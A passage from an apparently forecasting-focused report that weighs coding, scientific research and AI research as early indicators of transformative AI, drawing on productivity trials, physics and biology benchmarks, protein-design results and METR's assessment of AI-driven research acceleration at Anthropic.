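This limits what the rewrites show about new software. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that Fable 5.2 has built an operating system from scratch, so an agent doesn't always need an original to copy. But operating systems are among the best-documented kinds of software, and an engineer can quickly tell whether one starts up and runs programs. A payroll system for a company whose managers disagree about the rules would better test whether an agent can work without a specification.

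The need to check an AI's work is less restrictive in AI research. When engineers make a training program faster, they can check the new version against the old one, since both should give nearly the same results. They can do the same when they move a model to a new kind of chip. So AI may speed up parts of AI research well before it can turn a customer's vague request into a finished product.

### Whether programmers get more done

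The best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers found that it slowed them down. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

That result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in late 2025 and published estimates in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and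 others held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with.

Neither experiment covers the models of late 2026, and the reluctance to work without AI makes it hard to run another trial of the same design. The remaining evidence is field reports, such as those on the Bun and GitHub rewrites. These are striking, but they have no control group and come from projects that went well. The 2025 trial is also a reason to treat engineers' own estimates of time saved with caution. However, an error of the size METR found would not explain the difference between a year of a team's work and three and a half months, so the GitHub saving was probably large.

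Large savings on some projects are compatible with modest gains overall. If AI speeds up one part of a programmer's work, the total gain depends on how much time the other parts take:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of time that the faster part used to take, and k is how many times faster it has become. Suppose writing and testing code takes half of a programmer's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The programmer then works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if writing and testing code took no time, the programmer would work only twice as fast, because they would still have to find out what users want and review the result. Rewriting an existing program has a much larger s, since programmers settled most questions about what to build when they wrote the old one.

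### How coding does as a bellwether

Coding has a stronger causal link to transformative AI than mathematics does, but may leave less time to act. Laboratories can use a better coding model in their own research as soon as it exists, often before outsiders see its scores. A jump in coding ability is therefore partly an early stage of the automation of AI research. It could give a longer warning of automation in the wider economy, where companies also have to reorganise their work and many jobs involve little software.

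Benchmark scores often give false alarms. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, but the rise reflected broken tasks and copied answers as well as real progress. A completed rewrite of software that people depend on is more convincing evidence, because its users will notice faults that a test misses. It is still weak evidence of progress in fields where nobody has a reference version to compare with.

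Current coding tests can still measure improvement, but perhaps not for long. If FrontierCode 2.0 scores rose as fast as SWE-Bench Pro's did, about seven points a month, they would go from 49% to 80% in four to five months. Forecasters should expect to change tests about once a year and run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to connect the two series of scores.

Coding does worst on the criterion of resistance to targeted training. Programmers and their employers pay well for coding agents, so developers have a commercial reason to train for this work. Kan and colleagues, who chose GDPx's fields for their value to users of the most advanced models, included software engineering and left out industries such as government and real estate. A rise in coding scores may therefore reflect developers' investment in coding, and the transfer experiments give little reason to assume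 that other skills rose with it.

Training models directly on a domain weakens coding as an indicator less than it weakens mathematics. A model trained specifically for software engineering may be no better at law or biology, but it can still write the programs that AI research needs. A forecaster concerned with AI research should therefore check whether the new skill works on a laboratory's own code, regardless of why the developer trained it.

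## Scientific research as an indicator

Science is closer than mathematics or coding to the changes that would make AI transformative. New medicines, materials and energy sources come from research, so AI that could do research without people would soon change the economy. But a research project combines several kinds of work, and AI is much better at some than at others.

### The steps of research and their checks

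The times in this table are rough, and projects often go back to an earlier step.

| Step | How people check it | How long the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Other scientists judge its importance, and later work bears them out or doesn't | Years |
| Forming a hypothesis | A calculation or experiment that could prove it wrong | Hours to years |
| Calculating | A second method, or comparison with a known answer | Seconds to days |
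| Experimenting | Control samples and repeat runs | Days to months |
| Interpreting | Rival explanations and follow-up experiments | Days to years |

Theoretical scientists spend much of their time on calculations that a computer can often check, so the training methods that worked in mathematics should work for this part of science too. Experimental scientists have to test almost every idea in a laboratory. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A failed experiment may mean the hypothesis is wrong, or only that somebody contaminated a sample.

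Slow checks also limit the gains from faster thinking. Suppose a team needs six weeks to design a molecule and three weeks to test it. If AI cuts the design work to two days, each cycle shrinks from 63 days to 23, and the team completes about 16 cycles a year instead of six. Even if design took no time, the team could complete only 17. By contrast, a system that searches for proofs can make and check thousands of attempts in a day.

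Biology can be difficult for AI agents even when all the work happens on a computer. Anthropic gives examples from genetic databases, where an agent may treat a partial genome as complete or miss relevant records because their labels are inconsistent. The agent's program will still run, without any warning that the answer is wrong.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

If AI's progress in theoretical science tracks its progress in mathematics, AI should by now be very good at physicists' calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested this with 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The answers are easy to verify but hard to guess. Agents could search the web and write programs but got no hints.

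OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved 27. Astra still solved 46 without web search, so it seems to have memorised much of the physics literature. Each agent attempted the set only once, which makes small differences between them unreliable.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right every time. This makes the next test harder to build, because a single expert's solution isn't reliable enough to grade a model that makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the answer key.

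Another physics test from the same month produced lower scores. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results in 63 problems and to work out what follows from changed theoretical conditions in another 43. The models completed 49% to 68% of the derivations and, without outside material, 19% to 74% of the other problems. PHYRD marks the parts of a solution against a rubric, whereas TheoPhysEval marks only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted even when models had tools. Some low physics scores may also reflect bad marking. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading benchmarks found broken evaluations and scores close to the ceiling.

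### What "well-defined" leaves out

Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend a known result. Many contributors simply changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers. One problem moves a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Before anyone can set such a problem, somebody has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation.

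A well-defined problem also stays the same while the solver works on it. In real research, the original problem often proves too hard, and a good physicist then finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are poor at this. When asked for new problems, they also tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they would help explain why agents had settled famous problems in mathematics by October 2026 without a comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Unlike those mathematical problems, many of the great questions in physics have not been stated exactly.

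AI can save a great deal of time when a person supplies what it lacks. In *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a high-energy physics calculation using only text prompts. The paper took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts.

Agents can also do a lot of theoretical work with much less direction. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a field or topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. In a sixth area,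 the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet run.

Even in theoretical research, checking may become the slowest step once calculation takes little effort. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. Among those who said AI saved them time, 46% used over a quarter of the saved time to check its output.

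### Choosing what to investigate

Researchers have begun to measure the "taste" that Chandra and colleagues found lacking. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas. They compared the proposals with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that the 2026 papers cited, and 18% at matching those papers' ideas.

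Scoring proposals by their resemblance to human research could penalize a brilliant and original one. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were weaker rather than ahead of their time. But the experts were predicting success, and reviewers sometimes undervalue unusual ideas. According to the paper, the models mainly struggle to turn a promising direction into a concrete approach. TheoPhysEval problems leave out this step.

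*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of their own research ideas are worth trying. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments. Three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and judged that 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that ranking worked better than taking the first experiment the model wrote.

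Repeating this test in chemistry or biology would be useful, since the only way to learn whether a rejected idea was better is to try it. But trying hundreds of low-ranked ideas is affordable mainly when the experiments run on a computer.

### A trial of laboratory help

Good answers to written questions don't necessarily help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, which biosecurity experts worry AI could make easier. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

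| | With AI and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further through almost every step. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

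The trial provides little evidence about how well AI can do science itself. It measured how much AI helped beginners, who may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. It also used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. But it does show why a high score on a biology exam is weak evidence of progress in the laboratory. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

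### Research cycles run by AI

Robots have run narrow research cycles for many years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Adam, a 2009 system for studying the functions of genes, as the first fully autonomous loop from hypothesis to experiment and back. Adam worked only in a narrow, highly structured part of biology, but a forecaster who had chosen "first autonomous scientific discovery" as a milestone would have raised the alarm around 2009.

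Language models can work with a much wider range of questions. Ross King, who built Adam, now leads a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that has added language models to a later robot scientist, Eve. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system starts from knowledge of yeast's genome and metabolism, picks questions, recommends experiments and revises its hypotheses based on the results. King says people are still essential for setting priorities and judging the broader meaning of results. The university's announcement doesn't include the number of hypotheses that failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate to compare with later systems.

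In chemistry, Molecule.one and Google connected a team of AI agents to an automated laboratory. In one month, the system helped choose a promising area, planned and ran experiments, and analysed the results. According to Syzov's *New AI-Based Discovery in Chemistry* (2026), it would have failed without people, though it saved them much of the work.

The most informative numbers come from protein design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, which is how many medicines work. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, compared with 10% to 15% in typical campaigns. The models produced at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets.

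People chose the targets and wrote a detailed prompt of about 30,000 tokens. They then approved requests for things like network access, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no scientific guidance. Claude chose where on each target to aim, ran existing specialist design programs and selected the best candidates. This took 24 to 48 hours, whereas laboratory testing takes weeks.

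Claude went through the steps of research once but did not use the laboratory results to improve its designs, so this was not a full research cycle. The check was also unusually simple for biology, because it tested only whether a protein sticks to its target. A medicine must also be safe and work in the body, and Anthropic describes a strong binder as only the first step towards a medicine.

AI can also interpret routine data quickly. Claude Opus 5 calculated a chemical sample's purity from raw instrument files as 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. It finished both of its analyses within 25 minutes, while the laboratory's report came four days after the first measurement. Most of those four days must have been waiting, since a chemist usually needs an hour at most for the analysis. The example covers one sample with a known answer, and explaining a surprising result is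 much harder.

The dispute over another finding shows how hard it is to date a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude, with "only high-level direction" from scientists, had found a pattern of repeated DNA reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and that people carry out the laboratory's experiments. The agents found an undescribed pattern around a known enzyme, not a new sequence. Critics pointed to earlier research, and one biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. It is harder to work out what the enzyme does and whether anyone can use it, so the importance of the finding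 may not be clear for years.

### Early notice or late confirmation

Of the domains discussed so far, science has the strongest link to economic transformation. A steady flow of AI discoveries in fields as different as medicine and battery chemistry, confirmed by outside laboratories, would be much more likely if transformative AI were near than if it were far off. But this evidence would arrive late. Mathematics and coding scores would probably have risen long before, and AI might already be speeding up its own development. The discoveries would still give some warning of the wider economic effects, because companies need years to test a drug or build a factory.

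Progress in experimental science is also hard to measure precisely. When the two Claude models worked on all their targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's bound to their targets. With roughly 390 designs from each model, the margin of error on that four-point difference is about six percentage points either way, so weeks of laboratory work could not show which model was better. On one difficult target, Opus 4.8 succeeded where Mythos Preview, generally the more capable model, failed.

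Theoretical calculation gives earlier and clearer signals, but the best models already score near the maximum on the tests, and it adds little to what forecasters already learn from mathematics. Models have more room to improve on measures of research taste. However, developers could train models to imitate published papers, so closer agreement with human choices would need confirmation from experiments.

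Experimental results are harder to train for, but developers can still choose targets that make their models look good. Most of the target proteins in Anthropic's campaign were well-studied standard benchmarks. Competitions on new targets are a better measure because human entrants provide a comparison. On one target from an earlier Adaptyv competition, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound to the target, compared with 3.7% of the human entries. Repeating this comparison every year, on targets the AI companies did not choose, would give forecasters a consistent series.

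Laboratories may give the earliest warning. Adaptyv has built an automated laboratory to which both people and AI agents can send designs over the internet. If such services became much cheaper and faster, and covered many more kinds of experiment, models could learn from far more attempts. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that self-driving laboratories still mostly automate repeated procedures, while a person decides whether an experiment is feasible and informative. The machines also need human attention, according to the Scientific American article *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026).

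## AI research as an indicator

Progress in AI research could be a cause of transformative AI as well as an early sign of it. A model that helps build a better successor can improve performance even in fields where nobody has trained it. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. This feedback loop has probably begun at one company, but it is unclear whether it will strengthen or fade.

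### How the feedback works

AI researchers propose an idea, design an experiment, run it and interpret the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe how AI could take over parts of each step. It already writes much of the code for experiments, and in one early test it sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. The feedback runs as follows:

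1. AI does some of the research work faster than people could.
2. Researchers therefore find better training methods and data sooner.
3. The company uses these to train a better model, which its staff often start using before the public can.
4. The new model takes on more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

A better training method can help in many fields at once, as the transformer did. If it also lets models learn from fewer examples, they can learn jobs for which little training data exists. AI can also make the training material for a new field. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading company reported using internal AI tools to build about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model can practise. One person could not have built nearly as many without such tools.

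The cycle speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each doubling then takes 20% less time than the one before, the first five take about 40 months. If each takes 20% longer, they take about 89 months. AI helps with the research in both cases, so evidence that it helps doesn't show which case applies.

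### Where the feedback can fail

A company can run many copies of an AI researcher, but they all need chips to test their ideas. If experiments already occupy every chip, adding more AI researchers mostly lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. They can still help by writing more efficient code or choosing better experiments, so scarce computing power limits progress more when AI has poor judgement about what to try.

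John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks poor judgement still limits AI models. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he says models also can't check their own work well enough, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. People are often amazed by a new model, then notice its weaknesses within about a month. Schulman can't say how many more times this will happen.

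Extra code can also be worth less than the code people wrote before. In a discussion of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant says that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

The feedback could also help much more with some tasks than with others. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but has much less effect elsewhere. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some wider improvement. It is still a serious possibility for forecasters, because AI researchers need a score to tell whether an experiment worked, and tasks that are easy to check are the easiest to score.

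### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on the feedback from AI into AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work.

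The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main index estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
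| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic has made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the earlier rate. The figure is lower when all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

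Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times that rate without AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

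All these estimates concern tasks whose goal and standard of success researchers can state in advance. The index could double its pace while vaguer work, such as deciding what a company should build, progressed no faster. Millidge describes this kind of narrow feedback, and the assessment can't rule it out.

Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the estimate of AI's share largely on trust. The estimate is still useful, because METR is independent and saw far more evidence than any other outsider has described seeing.

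### Other explanations for the speed-up

Reasoning models may explain the acceleration instead. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it. After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

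This would help to explain why the speed-up is smaller when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up. A change of training method should raise the rate of progress once, whereas feedback from AI research should keep raising it. A year of data can't easily distinguish the two.

Part of the increase may also have come from a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user re-plotted METR's data and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the pace before Mythos. The user notes that METR argues in its assessment against a jump as the only explanation.

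Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump with no change in pace, but that unreleased internal models make this argument untenable. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who track public benchmarks may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it begins.

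### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of two things: training compute, and a "compute multiplier" that represents how much better methods get out of it. Suppose AI speeds up only the methods. If overall progress becomes k times as fast, then:

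speed-up in methods = k + (k − 1) × (old growth from compute ÷ old growth from methods)

If k is 2 and compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as methods did, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. This matches Cotra's estimate.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To find improvements three times as fast with the same chips, a company would need nine times the labour. This table applies the calculation to several of METR's estimates, assuming that AI labour caused the whole speed-up.

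| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.35 to 2.8 times | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.85 to 4.8 times | 15 to 23 times |

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. That is like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day, which is more useful than giving them nine extra colleagues. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about 12 times.

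The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 allows for almost any effect on labour, from slight to more than twentyfold. Self-reports are also a poor check. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

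### What the available measures record

AI companies now publish several figures on AI's role in their research. They measure effort (how much work AI does), output (how much code or how many experiments that work produces) or speed (how quickly models improve). Effort and output can rise a lot without much change in speed.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of research work that AI does. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages from July 2026. Claude investigated how people had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude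 was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

This measures effort, and a model from the same family does the rating. It also can't account for a large speed-up by itself. If the 26% used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold effect on labour would have to come mostly from work people and AI do together.

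OpenAI publishes figures on how much its researchers use coding agents. Patel reports that the heaviest-using tenth of them went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this use at the prices outside customers pay, not at what the agents cost OpenAI. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. These figures also measure effort, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless experiment raises all of them.

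OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. In September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. OpenAI's November update also reports the number of lines of code changed and experiments run, which measure output, and an internal version of the ECI, whose growth rate measures speed.

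Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026, several of which are for overseeing AI rather than tracking progress. The table classifies the ones most useful for early warning, alongside the companies' own metrics.

| Measure | What it records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI (Anthropic) | Effort | AI may lead only the less important tasks |
| Agent use (OpenAI) | Effort | Agents may do work of little value |
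| Code and experiments (OpenAI) | Output | More experiments may not yield more discoveries |
| Growth of a capability index (METR, OpenAI) | Speed | Developers may train for the benchmarks |
| Researchers' time, from tracking software (Chan) | Effort | Priorities may change for other reasons |
| Share of research spending that goes on compute (Chan) | Effort | Chip prices or strategy may change |
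| Defects in AI-generated work (Chan) | Quality of output | Reviewers may miss AI's mistakes |
| Staff estimates of time saved (Chan) | Speed, as staff perceive it | People judge their own speed poorly |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score (Chan) | Speed | The gain may not come from AI's help |

Among indicators from AI research, the yearly gain in the efficiency of AI methods is the closest to what a forecaster needs. If a company can reach the same score with half as much compute as a year ago, its methods have become twice as efficient. A sustained rise in that yearly gain would be hard to explain by spending alone, although some methods work better at larger scale. Research headcount is a much weaker signal than it seems, because human researchers may become more valuable until AI can replace them entirely.

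A randomised trial would be the best way to attribute a speed-up to AI, but such trials are becoming harder to run. Some developers refuse to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its measurements of the time people spent on a task were unreliable when they ran several agents at once.

### Company thresholds as warning lines

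Some AI companies name a level of AI research automation in advance that they will treat as a warning. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets its line at "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold under two conditions:

- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
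- AI's work on the research could plausibly be the reason, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold concerns acceleration, so Anthropic can meet it well before AI does all the research. METR, in its review of the earlier risk report, criticised Anthropic for overlooking that possibility in its argument.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought the company already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said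 it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the warning came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, almost four months brings as much progress as nearly eight months did before. The delay isn't surprising, since an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish whether the true figure is above or below 2. The multiple is also smaller if the baseline includes the speed-up from reasoning models.

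Including expected progress makes the threshold more useful as an early warning, because a company can act before the acceleration appears in its data. But it also makes the threshold depend on private forecasts. A company preparing to sell shares may want investors to believe its research is speeding up, while one facing regulation may prefer to understate the acceleration. Regular outside assessments would make the declaration easier to trust, and Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations continuing access.

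### How much notice AI research gives

AI research has the strongest causal link to rapid AI progress of any domain considered here, but it may leave the least time to act. Toner and colleagues rank its tasks in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting research strategy. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to reach each level. However, evidence about the top levels may appear only shortly before full automation, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two.

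Public tests also lag behind the stronger internal models that companies use for research. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, evaluated public models for their November update. Toner and colleagues think research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is therefore worth tracking separately.

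A speedup in AI research could give more notice of wider economic change if AI systems still need new data for each field. It could also be a false alarm if it lasts only a year or two before AI runs out of improvements it can find.

### Two readings of the same evidence

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind estimate the chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very quickly, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%.

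Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether better software could drive the feedback with a fixed stock of chips and little new real-world data. An explosion would require AI to keep finding more efficient ways to use the same resources through many rounds of improvement, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect that. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and weaknesses such as the need for so much data would soon disappear.

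Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (1 to 1). AI that could beat any video game wouldn't provide it, because Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect AI at least that capable. Full automation of AI research in 2027 would be much stronger evidence. Its absence that year would count only moderately against Kokotajlo's view, since Kokotajlo gives that outcome a little under a 50% chance.

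Toner and colleagues found that experts at their workshop often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed. The report describes four:

| Model | AI's share of today's research tasks | Pace of progress | People's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises towards 100% | Keeps accelerating | Almost disappears |
| Fizzle | Rises | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks |
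| Amdahl's law | Rises until only hard-to-automate tasks remain | Limited by those tasks | Remains close |
| Expanding pie | Rises | May be very fast | Moves to new kinds of work |

AI's share of today's tasks rises in all four models, so Anthropic's increase from under 1% to 26% does little to distinguish between them.

Experts can also explain away evidence against their own view. At the 2025 workshop, for example, people who expected slow progress took models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software tools and predicted quick improvement. Scores on computer-use tests have since risen quickly, which supports the second group on that point. But the first group can reply that developers trained models for the task and that other weaknesses will be harder to fix.

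Two kinds of evidence would separate the models better. If progress kept accelerating for another year or two without faster growth in compute, a one-off gain from reasoning models would become a much less likely explanation. If researchers kept finding new work that AI can't do, that would support the expanding-pie model. Anthropic's index could miss this new work if the company keeps scoring only the tasks it collected in July 2026, because AI could take over all of those tasks while people moved on to others.

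## Combining early and late domains into a warning system

A forecaster who watches mathematics, coding and AI research also has to find out whether the gains are reaching ordinary jobs. The most direct way is to give models real professional work and grade it as an employer would. Such tests take many hours of skilled people's time, so few exist.

### Tests of professional work

In October 2026 Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

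*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch graded AI models' work by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

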